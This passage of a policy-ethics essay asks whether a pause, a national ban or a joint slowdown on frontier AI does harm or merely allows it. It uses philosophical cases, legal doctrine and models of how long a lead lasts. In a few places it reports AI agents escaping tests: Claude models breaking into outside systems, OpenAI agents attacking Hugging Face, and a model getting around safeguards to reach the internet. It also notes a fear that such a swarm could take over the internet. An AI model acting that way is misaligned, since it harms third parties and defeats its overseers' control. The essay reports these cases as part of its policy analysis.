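But Anthropic also puts pressure on its rivals. Amodei admits that leading the field helps the company raise others' standards but also "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad bargain. He argues that by racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), Anthropic leads others to race too, as well as to copy its precautions, which he considers woefully inadequate. He also points out that, on Amodei's own account, a company can set an example without being in first place. This seems to be his most damaging objection, because the shield argument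 usually assumes that a careful company must stay at the front to be of any use.

Others share his worry. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. Some argue that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. These criticisms are evidence of what informed critics believe, but they don't measure how much faster OpenAI or Google moved because of Anthropic.

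Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. A company that protects the public from careless developers should have fewer such accidents than they do. The comparison isn't simple, because OpenAI's models also broke out of a test that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic investigated its own cases and found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. Still, it is hard to argue from this record that the public is much safer when Anthropic's model is ahead than when OpenAI's is.

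If the pressure to race outweighs the protection, Anthropic isn't a barrier, and stopping would reduce the danger instead of allowing it to continue. Its rivals' behavior during the delay would be some evidence either way. If they weakened their safeguards or hurried their next models because Anthropic was waiting, the fear in version 3.0 would look justified. But six weeks is a short time, and OpenAI had its own reasons for caution. Lotz reports that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

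## A national ban that leaves foreign developers free

A government that bans AI development stops other people's work, whereas a company that pauses withholds its own. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would stop both careful and careless American developers, while foreign ones could continue. If careful developers do protect the public, Congress would be removing protection that others provide, which looks worse than a company ceasing to provide its own.

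### What the bill would do

The bill would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to build or deploy superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. In their summary of the proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar also include systems that someone could easily modify to match people across a broad range of tasks.

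The bill would also immediately pause work on any system whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before any public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

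A third provision could reach systems that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion article hostile to the bill, quotes the bill's list of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The traits include the ability to automate AI research, to hack into computers by getting around restrictions, and to deceive people. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models can already do the first two. So on a literal reading the bill bans some current models, although Casar says it wouldn't pause all AI. The penalties run to 20 years in prison and cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

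Congress can't regulate a laboratory in Beijing, so the bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, gives the aim as preventing anyone in the world from developing it. But the American pause wouldn't wait for an agreement. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without one. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a "permanent, unilateral ban".

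The bill is unlikely to pass, since the Republican-controlled Congress has struggled to agree even on much milder rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill is still a useful case because it is a real proposal for one country to stop first and negotiate later.

### Taking someone else's net

Suppose the bill passes. A careful American company stops training models, a careless foreign one takes the lead, and its model helps someone start an epidemic that the American company's presence would have prevented. When Anthropic stopped voluntarily in a similar story, it was like Bob driving off in his own car. Congress is more like the enemy who takes the firefighter's net, although its motives are much better.

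On McMahan's rule, this difference is enough to change the verdict. Removing a barrier merely allows harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and Congress didn't train the company's models or pay its staff. If the government counted as a provider because of its research grants, courts and roads, it would be a provider of nearly everything in the country and could take anybody's net without doing harm.

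Barry and Øverland would probably say that Congress enables the epidemic, though they don't extend their analysis to laws. Woollard does extend hers to laws, but she hasn't discussed bans on AI. If we extend her conditions to a ban, Congress is still connected to the epidemic through the absence of the careful model, and whether Congress does or allows harm depends on whether the victims had the right kind of claim to that model.

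### Does anyone have a claim to the developer's work?

The public doesn't own a company's models. Companies train them on the writing of millions of people, and this may entitle the writers to payment or a share of the profits. But it doesn't give them a right to the models' protection, just as someone who mined the iron in a stranger's car has no right to shelter behind the car.

Some people do have claims to particular models, however, and the ban on possession matters here. Suppose a hospital pays for an AI model that finds and repairs weaknesses in its computers. The model is good at hacking, so the law forbids it. An attacker then uses a foreign model to break in through a weakness that the hospital's model would have repaired, and patients die. The hospital had rented this protection, so in Woollard's sense the protection belonged to the hospital. To the hospital, at least, Congress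 has done something close to taking Victor's car. The case is even clearer if the hospital owns a copy of the model and runs it on its own machines.

Protection can also come from a third party. If a stranger has left her car in the boulder's path for Victor's sake, Bob does harm by driving it away, even though Victor doesn't own it and the stranger never owed it to him. A careful developer might be like this stranger. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' profits. The public can't sue to enforce that purpose, but as with the stranger's car, people don't need an enforceable right to a protection for its removal to count as doing harm. They need only the owner's permission to use it as protection.

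A charter seems too general to give this permission. It commits a company to benefiting the public, but doesn't set aside any particular model as protection against rivals. Anthropic's free service for finding flaws in open-source software is a better candidate, because the company offers it to named projects for their protection. On Woollard's account, Congress would do harm if it passed a law that closed the service and an attacker exploited a flaw the service would have found. If Anthropic closed the service itself, it would merely allow the same harm, because it would be removing its own barrier rather than someone else's.

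It is harder to show that models nobody has trained yet meet either condition. Woollard counts the absence of the victim's car as part of the sequence because, by default, other people leave alone the property we are using. Nobody is using next year's model yet, so this reason doesn't apply to it. She does treat preventing a barrier from forming together with removing one, and a policeman who stops a firefighter from bringing a net to a burning building seems to do harm to the person who jumps. But the firefighter already has the net and is bringing it to someone, while a developer's next model is more like a net he hopes to design after finding investors.

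Finally, Americans might have a claim against Congress that rests on more than need, because they pay taxes and obey laws partly in return for protection. This claim gives Congress a strong reason not to leave them exposed, and could make even allowing harm to them hard to justify. But it doesn't entitle them to a company's model, just as Victor's right to police protection doesn't entitle him to a stranger's car. It also doesn't cover a Kenyan who dies in the same epidemic.

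### A lorry full of explosives

On the argument so far, Congress seems to do harm when it takes away tools that people own, rent or have permission to rely on, and to allow harm when it stops work on new models. But permission counts only if the owner was entitled to give it. Suppose the stranger shelters Victor with a lorry full of unstable explosives, parked next to a school. The lorry would stop the boulder, but it might also blow up. The council tows it away and the boulder kills Victor.

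The stranger probably could not make the lorry Victor's protection just by saying so, because she had no right to leave it there. If so, Victor needed the lorry but it was not his protection, and the council allowed his death. People who think the most advanced models could kill everyone believe a careful developer is in the stranger's position. On their premise, a ban merely allows whatever harm foreign developers go on to do, even if the careful company sincerely meant its models as protection.

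Someone who thinks these models are about as dangerous as an ordinary parked car will reach the opposite verdict about the free security service. On that view, the company was entitled to offer it, people were entitled to use it, and Congress does harm by taking it away.

Either verdict can follow from Woollard's conditions, depending on how dangerous the careful company's own work is. Supporters and opponents of the ban already disagreed about that, so Barry's complaint about ownership applies here too.

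Cappelletti quotes two supporters of the bill who work for AI developers, a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer supports it because he thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe. They don't own their employers' models, so they can't withdraw permission to use them. But their support still matters, just as it should worry Victor if the people who loaded the lorry asked the council to tow it.

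### The foreign developer's choice

Unlike a boulder, a foreign company decides whether to build a dangerous model. Because of that decision, Congress might not count as doing the harm, even if the victims had a claim to the barrier.

Suppose a gunman has threatened Maria, so she hires a bodyguard. A stranger locks the bodyguard in a cupboard, and the gunman shoots her. If the threat had been a boulder instead of a gunman, Woollard would say that the stranger did harm, because Maria had a contract with her bodyguard. But the gunman could have chosen not to shoot. Most people would probably say that he killed Maria and that the stranger helped him.

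Lawyers have long argued about cases in which a second person's act comes between the first person's act and the harm. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal law, examines what it calls the autonomy doctrine, which the legal scholar Glanville Williams defended, building on Hart and Honoré. The doctrine holds the last person to make a "free, deliberate and informed" choice responsible for the result, along with any accomplices, but not others who acted earlier. In Kennedy (No 2), a man died after injecting himself with a drug that the defendant had supplied. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the supplier hadn't caused the death, because an informed adult had decided to inject himself.

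The doctrine appears to excuse Congress, but it would also excuse the careless foreign company that opponents of the ban mostly fear. That company freely chooses to release its model without knowing that the model will help start an epidemic, while the terrorist who uses it does know. If only the last free and informed choice matters, the terrorist bears all the responsibility. Few people who worry about careless developers would accept that. And if the epidemic starts by accident, with no terrorist, nobody may have made a fully informed choice, so the doctrine doesn't clearly excuse anyone.

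Courts don't apply it consistently either. In one case the article discusses, a suspect used a person as a shield, and a police officer fired and killed that person. The officer had acted freely enough to face civil liability for negligence, yet his shot didn't relieve the suspect of responsibility for the death. In Wallace, a woman poured acid over a former lover as he slept, leaving him in constant pain and in need of full-time nursing. He later asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where doctors confirmed that he was of sound mind and gave him a lethal injection. His decision was deliberate and informed. The trial judge ruled that there was no case for murder, but the Court of Appeal disagreed, saying the jury should decide whether the man's suicide had been reasonably foreseeable. The jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

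If foreseeability decides the matter, Congress has a weak case, because critics have told it what foreign developers may do. But the article suggests that pressure may explain why the courts treated Kennedy differently from two other cases, including one in which a victim refused a life-saving blood transfusion for religious reasons. In both of those cases, the first person had attacked someone and forced others to react, whereas the supplier in Kennedy put no pressure on the man who died. An American ban wouldn't force a foreign company to be careless. It might even give the company less reason to hurry by removing its fastest competitors, unless the company saw a chance to take the lead permanently. The ban resembles Kennedy in this respect, so Congress has a fairly good case that it isn't responsible in the way the acid attacker was.

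Congress may still have something to do with the harm. If your neighbour unlocks your front door while you are away and a burglar walks in, you would hardly accept the burglar's free choice as an excuse from your neighbour, because the lock was there to keep out people who make that choice. The article describes a related principle from a Supreme Court case called Hughes, that courts should hold a defendant responsible only for the kinds of risk that the broken rule exists to prevent. The principle was meant to limit responsibility, but it also helps explain why your neighbour is partly responsible for the burglary, since the risk of burglary is what makes it wrong to unlock other people's doors.

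If careful developers are a shield against careless ones, a careless developer's choice is no more surprising than the burglar's, so the shield argument can't be dismissed just because foreigners make their own decisions. Woollard makes an exception for harm that comes about wholly through another person's independent will. But the cases of the neighbour and the stranger with the cupboard suggest reading "wholly" strictly, because in both the harm also required someone to remove a barrier.

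The foreign developer's choice seems to weaken the charge against Congress without defeating it. Exposing someone to a killer is bad, but it is usually less bad than killing them. Timing may matter too. A company that was already building a dangerous model when the ban passed is like a gunman already on his way up the stairs. If a company drops its safeguards only because the American developers are gone, its own decision accounts for more of the harm, as it would for a man who had no thought of burglary until he saw an open door.

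### The dangerous companies at home

The ban would stop every American developer, not just the careful company that the shield argument focuses on. In the analogy, the council tows away the car that shelters Victor, but it may also chain up several boulders on its side of the hill.

This matters a great deal to whether the law is justified, but it doesn't change whether Congress did or allowed the harm in any particular death. If Congress does harm to the hospital's patients, it does so even if it has saved more people elsewhere.

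Suppose that, without the ban, a person has a chance *d* of dying because of an American model and a chance *f* of dying because of a foreign one. The ban removes the American danger but raises the foreign one to *F*. If the dangers are independent, the ban makes her safer whenever *F* is less than *d* + *f*(1 − *d*). With invented figures of 6% for *d* and 4% for *f*, this threshold is about 9.8%, so the foreign danger could more than double before the ban made her less safe. If *d* is only 1%, the threshold is just under 5%, so a rise in the foreign danger from 4% to 5% would make her less safe.

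The case for the ban is therefore much stronger if American developers are dangerous, and these include the careful company, whose own models may cause accidents. Opponents who compare one careful American company with one careless foreign company leave out most of *d*. If supporters mention only American dangers, they are assuming that *F* will stay close to *f*, and whether it does depends on what the government does next.

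### Putting up another barrier

A council that removes Victor's car and puts a concrete wall in its place hasn't harmed him if the wall stops the boulder. If the wall is weaker than the car and gives way, Victor's death still depends on the missing car, so building the wall doesn't entitle the council to say that it merely allowed his death. But the council has a better justification than one that left the road empty, and it would have an even better one if it had built the wall before removing the car.

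The bill's pause would start immediately, while agreements with other countries could take years. Controls on computer chips are the closest thing to an existing barrier to foreign developers. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using such data centres outside China to run American chips without importing them.

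The rule may slow them considerably. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That is the company's own worst-case forecast, and a licensing rule may leave it with some access.

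Even in the worst case, the chip controls would only delay a foreign company. Suppose one is six months behind the Americans when the ban begins, and the controls halve its speed. It would take about a year instead of six months to reach the point where the Americans stopped, and then it would pass them. Releases twice as far apart may not mean progress at half the speed, though, since each one might be a bigger step. During a short pause, the delay could replace much of the protection that a careful American leader gives, if it gives any. A permanent ban would need more lasting protection.

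Chip controls would also matter more after a ban than before it. American companies would own many chips that they could no longer use to train large models, and would want to rent them out. Renting them to a careless foreign developer would contribute to whatever it built, whereas the ban itself would only remove competitors. A bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 would both halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without such laws.

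However, the new barrier would be less secure because it would belong to the government. Enforcing chip controls takes licensing staff and customs officers, so if a later president dropped the controls to get a trade deal, Woollard's test would probably classify the result as allowing harm. The government could therefore withdraw this barrier more easily than the one people would have lost, which it couldn't take from them without doing harm, at least where they had a claim to it.

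Similar bans in other countries would be better than any wall, because they would stop the foreign developers. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI, a campaign group, is working with legislators in several countries to introduce them, and British lawmakers are pressing for one. China matters most, and Sanders has urged President Trump to agree limits on AI with President Xi Jinping, including a ban on superintelligence. But Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever reached superintelligence first would win. He spoke in the same week that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill and Xi visited Washington.

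## The leading companies slow down together: the September 2026 proposal

On 12 September 2026 the heads of the four leading American AI companies publicly backed a slower pace of development. If they all slowed, a careful company would not have to stop while careless American rivals carried on. Chinese developers could still catch up, though, so the companies might be removing a barrier by giving up their own head start.

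### What the companies agreed to

Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until the industry had shared safety standards (Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

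Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. His plan has three steps:

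1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress.

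The other companies promised less. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right", and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed in public. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) says that all this took nine hours. None of the four named a speed or a date.

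On 29 September the companies' leaders met President Trump at the White House. Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". So within three weeks the industry had agreed to a fair amount of oversight but had made almost no commitment to slow down.

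Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and in November it announced its six-week delay. Amodei also proposed a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. OpenAI has slowed too, though partly by accident. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed the company by weeks to months.

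### How long a head start lasts

Suppose leaders and followers normally improve at the same speed, and let *L* be the lead, measured in months of progress at that speed. If the leaders slow to a fraction *f* of that speed and the followers don't slow down, the lead shrinks by 1 − *f* months every month and disappears after *L*/(1 − *f*) months. A six-month lead would last a year if the leaders slowed to half speed, and two and a half years if they slowed to four-fifths speed.

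A smaller slowdown makes the lead last longer, but the total delay is the same. After a year at half speed, the leaders are six months behind where they would have been. After two and a half years at four-fifths speed, they have made 24 months of progress in 30, so they are again six months behind. Whatever speed they choose, they can give up only *L* months before the followers catch up.

It therefore matters a lot when they spend those months. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

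The head start doesn't seem long enough to provide an extra year. Parrack estimates that the US leads China in research by a few months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also Chinese, so the lead over them is at least as long, though probably not much longer. If the followers keep their pace, that lead gives the leading companies only a few extra months. Gaining a year requires the followers to slow down too, or chip controls to hold them back.

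Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, agrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the lead is too short, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

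The companies' actions so far use up very little of the lead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a six-week training delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates from his model that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. A delay of that size amounts to moving at roughly 94% of full speed for six weeks. At that rate, a three-month lead would last about four years.

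Lifland expects the proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, if applied to every improvement from January 2027, to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If only American companies had to wait, they could lose most of their lead.

### Followers who copy

The calculation assumes that followers keep their pace whatever the leaders do. The best reason to doubt this is that followers may be copying the leaders' models. In July Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. A developer that relies on distillation has less to copy when the leaders' models improve more slowly.

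Suppose that a share *c* of the followers' progress comes from copying, and that this share slows in proportion to the leaders. The followers then move at 1 − *c* + *cf*, and the lead lasts *L*/((1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)) months. With leaders at half speed, some invented values of *c* give these results:

| Share of progress from copying | A three-month lead lasts | A six-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
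| None | 6 months | 12 months |
| One third | 9 months | 18 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three quarters | 24 months | 48 months |
| All | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

If the leaders work at half speed and half of the followers' progress comes from copying them, a six-month lead lets the leaders delay their progress by a year before the followers catch up. That is the low end of what Amodei hopes for.

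The real share is hard to know, but there is a hint that it isn't small. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. A Chinese company working entirely alone at that disadvantage would fall behind by almost half a month every month. If the gap is still only a few months, copying is probably part of the reason. Another explanation is that computing power has only recently started to matter this much, as AI models took over more of the research.

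The model is too favorable to the leaders in one respect. Followers may not have finished copying what already exists, so they could keep advancing for a while after the leaders slowed. A spy who stole a finished model could also close the gap immediately. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal models this way, and he doubts that the companies are on course to protect themselves against a state. He counts the time to improve security as one of the benefits of slowing down.

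The head start is therefore a poor barrier even when the leaders go at full speed. To the extent that followers copy the leaders, faster progress by the leaders also speeds up the followers.

### What the public would lose

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) gives the popular form of the shield argument. But a slowdown would bring a dangerous, carelessly built Chinese model closer only if it gave Chinese developers something extra, such as chips, staff or a new reason to hurry. Otherwise, the model would arrive on the same day as it would have anyway if they kept their own pace, and later if they copied the Americans.

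The public might lose a defence. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best tools for defending people against AI that others build carelessly. If the American models were six months behind where they would have been, they might miss a flaw that an attacker's model finds. This is a real loss, though its size depends on what a lead is good for. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but asks which capabilities it needs to lead in, by how much, and how a small advantage in models turns into military domination.

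Parrack's partial answer is that the main protection is the number of chips. He estimates that the United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI, so even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. Pacing would leave this advantage intact, because he defines it as limiting research while continuing to deploy existing models. Mowshowitz, who criticises Anthropic for racing, also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But extra defenders don't help against an attack that none of them can recognise.

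### Who is entitled to a head start?

The leading companies own their models and chips, but they don't own their lead, which also depends on their staff's continued work and on whatever holds their rivals back. Similarly, a runner who is ten metres ahead owns her shoes but has no claim to the ten metres, and neither do the spectators who bet on her.

Extending Woollard's test to the lead therefore gives the same result as when Anthropic stops alone. If the leaders slow down and an attack succeeds because a better defence is missing, they allow the attack.

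The American government has a better claim than the public, because its chip controls help to create the lead. But that part of the lead belongs to the government, and the companies don't remove it by training models more slowly. Even a government department that had paid for a defensive model would be in the same position as Anthropic's customers. The company would wrong the department by breaking its contract, but it would still only be allowing the harm.

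Allowing harm doesn't become doing harm because several owners act together. Suppose Bob's car and his neighbour Ann's car are both in the boulder's path, and either would be enough to stop it. Victor is safe if only Bob drives away, but he dies if Bob and Ann agree to leave together. Each of them withdraws only their own car, so on a natural extension of Woollard's account each allows the death.

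Bob may also have talked Ann into leaving. That is a positive fact about Bob, and it concerns someone else's car, but it affects Victor only through the car's absence. If Ann merely happened to park there, Victor had no claim to her car. Amodei is like Bob here, since he persuaded other companies to consider withholding their own work. A government that forced them to stop would be more like a stranger who towed both cars.

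The agreement still makes a moral difference, because Bob and Ann together could have arranged for one car to stay, which neither could do alone. When Anthropic alone delays its next model, the public still has whatever protection the other American leaders provide, and they are only a few months away. If all the leaders slow down, nobody is left to take over, so the companies have more reason to check what protection they are withdrawing and to keep some of it in place. They could train new models more slowly while still using the old ones to look for security flaws, which is roughly what Parrack recommends.

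A joint slowdown also removes danger that a lone pause leaves. Anthropic gave up its 2023 promise largely because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if a responsible one stopped. If those developers slow down too, that reason no longer applies within the United States. In the analogy, Ann's car may be leaking petrol.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely in public on 12 September, to slow down, and that it would reduce the value of subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

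The plaintiffs seem to think AI could be dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that it "could kill us all" if powerful companies controlled safety through private, self-serving agreements. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. That fits a 1961 Supreme Court ruling, in a case about railway companies, that competitors may lobby together even for laws that would restrict competition.

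Amodei anticipated the problem and used his essay to ask the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption or a new law before beginning.

American law strongly presumes that competition is good for the public. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety motive doesn't easily excuse them. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. If engineers thought competition was dangerous in their trade, they had to make that argument to Congress rather than the courts.

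However, the plaintiffs still have to prove there was an agreement. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007) the Supreme Court held that it isn't enough for competitors to behave alike. Three executives agreed with a rival's essay on the day it appeared, which is suggestive, but this looks like weak evidence of a deal because neither they nor Amodei said how much slower their companies would go, and the White House accord makes it look weaker.

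### Does competition set the baseline?

The subscribers compare the slowdown with what "competition would otherwise produce". If that is the normal course of events, slower progress is a departure from it, and the slowdown might count as doing harm under Woollard's rule about presuppositions.

Competition law doesn't quite supply this baseline, because it never requires a company to go fast. An actor's contract requires him to be on stage, but Google could halve its research budget tomorrow for its own reasons, and its subscribers would have no claim under the Sherman Act. The law requires competitors to make such decisions separately.

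So an illegal agreement harms subscribers only if the companies would have gone faster without it, and it isn't obvious that they would have. OpenAI had delayed a launch before the essay appeared, and its later pauses followed accidents with its own agents.

If the subscribers can prove both the agreement and its effect, they have a fairly good case that the companies harmed them. Competition law is a norm we can identify without first deciding who harmed whom, so even the restricted normative reading of "normal" can use it. But their loss is a somewhat worse chatbot for the money, and it wouldn't take an enormous benefit to justify that.

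The case is much weaker for someone who dies in an attack that faster progress would have prevented. Suppose the companies are already slowing down together when Congress grants Amodei's waiver, and they continue with the same effects on the same people. If competition law fixed the moral baseline, they would have done harm before the waiver and merely allowed it afterward. That is tolerable in a dispute about subscriptions, because what customers may demand from sellers depends partly on the law, but it is hard to believe when someone is killed. Competition law protects customers, and it was never meant to settle what a company owes a stranger in another country who has never used its chatbot.

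A simpler objection to treating fast progress as normal is that nobody would think to mention a normal presupposition, but people mention the speed of AI progress all the time, including in open letters, lawsuits and White House meetings. Progress was also markedly slower a few months before the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. He calls the current race a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. Even if he is wrong about that, a race that people argue over this much isn't part of the background.

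Perhaps people assume that AI companies will compete, though not that they will move at any particular speed. If so, it is the companies' cooperation that contradicts what people assume. This helps the subscribers a little but hardly helps the shield argument.

### Incumbents and the view from Beijing

Karpf mainly objects to who made the proposal. When Amodei called for everyone to slow down, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, was preparing to sell shares, and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. A company in the lead has an obvious reason to suggest that everyone slow down. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he doesn't think the industry should police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026) are blunter in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

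Altman's reply helps them, because it is harder to insist on an exemption when a main competitor says the work can begin without one. Amodei also wrote that a coordinated strategy would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a critic of incumbents would expect him to want.

It would be odd for a slowdown both to entrench the leaders and to hand their lead to China, because followers gain on the leaders if only the leaders slow down. Both complaints can be right only if the rules affect some followers more than others, for example if expensive audits kept out small American companies while Chinese companies ignored them. That could happen, but this is an objection to how the rules are designed, and exempting small developers would address much of it.

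Amodei's essay also asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese access to data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry condemned the essay. To the Chinese government, the American head start looks like the threat rather than a barrier that protects the public.

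An equal slowdown would not be neutral either. If both sides drop to half speed, the American lead is still six months of progress at the old pace, but China needs twelve months instead of six to reach the point where the Americans are today. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten restrictions to get a mutual deal.

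The objection is partly fair. Nobody is entitled to a head start, permanent or temporary. But it doesn't follow that China is entitled to catch up, or that its people would be safer if it did so at full speed. Woollard's test doesn't help in this dispute, because neither government accepts the other's account of what belongs to whom. The two governments have still cooperated to some extent. Amodei welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents.

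### When slowness becomes normal

Baselines can change, and when Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace, he was partly hoping that this baseline would change. Suppose the companies make a firm public pledge and keep it for three years, everyone comes to rely on it, and then one of them returns to full speed.

If the company's own new model kills somebody, the company has done harm with or without the pledge. The pledge matters for harm that comes through other companies. Suppose the others see the first company speed up, they drop their own precautions to keep pace, and one of their models causes a disaster. The first company is connected to that disaster mostly by having ended its restraint. Before the pledge, the absence of restraint would have been an ordinary background condition, because nobody expected any. After people have planned around that restraint for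 three years, its absence looks much more like the missing actor. Woollard's rule then suggests that the company helped to do the harm, at least if the others' free decisions don't break the causal chain.

Other people's reliance on the companies' promise supports the same conclusion without any theory of presuppositions. If a government put off passing a law because the companies had promised to restrain themselves, a sudden return to racing would leave it worse off than if they had never promised. Its citizens could reasonably object, even if the return to racing counted as allowing harm.

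Nothing that happened in September comes close to this. "Dario is right" isn't a promise, and a company that is considering slowing down may decide against it. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is firm, but it concerns inspection, not speed. Its two-week waiting period is an experiment. Anthropic also withdrew a much more explicit pledge in February, so a company's pledge can't be taken for granted. For now, nobody would be surprised if a company went back to full speed.

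Firmer pledges would bring legal trouble. For others to rely on a slowdown, the companies would have to say how much slower they will go and for how long, and let outsiders check. Embedded evaluators could do this, much as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. But if the four competitors promised each other a definite speed, they would give the subscribers the evidence that their lawsuit seems to lack. A waiting period imposed by Congress would avoid this problem, because the companies could obey it without making an agreement with one another.

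## A pause and the patient waiting for a cure

A slowdown could also lead to deaths from illness. If AI would have found a cure for some cancer in three years and a pause makes it five, people will die in between who would otherwise have lived. In one respect this is harder for supporters of a pause than the case of the foreign developer, because nobody else's free choice comes between the pause and the deaths.

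### Bostrom's risky operation

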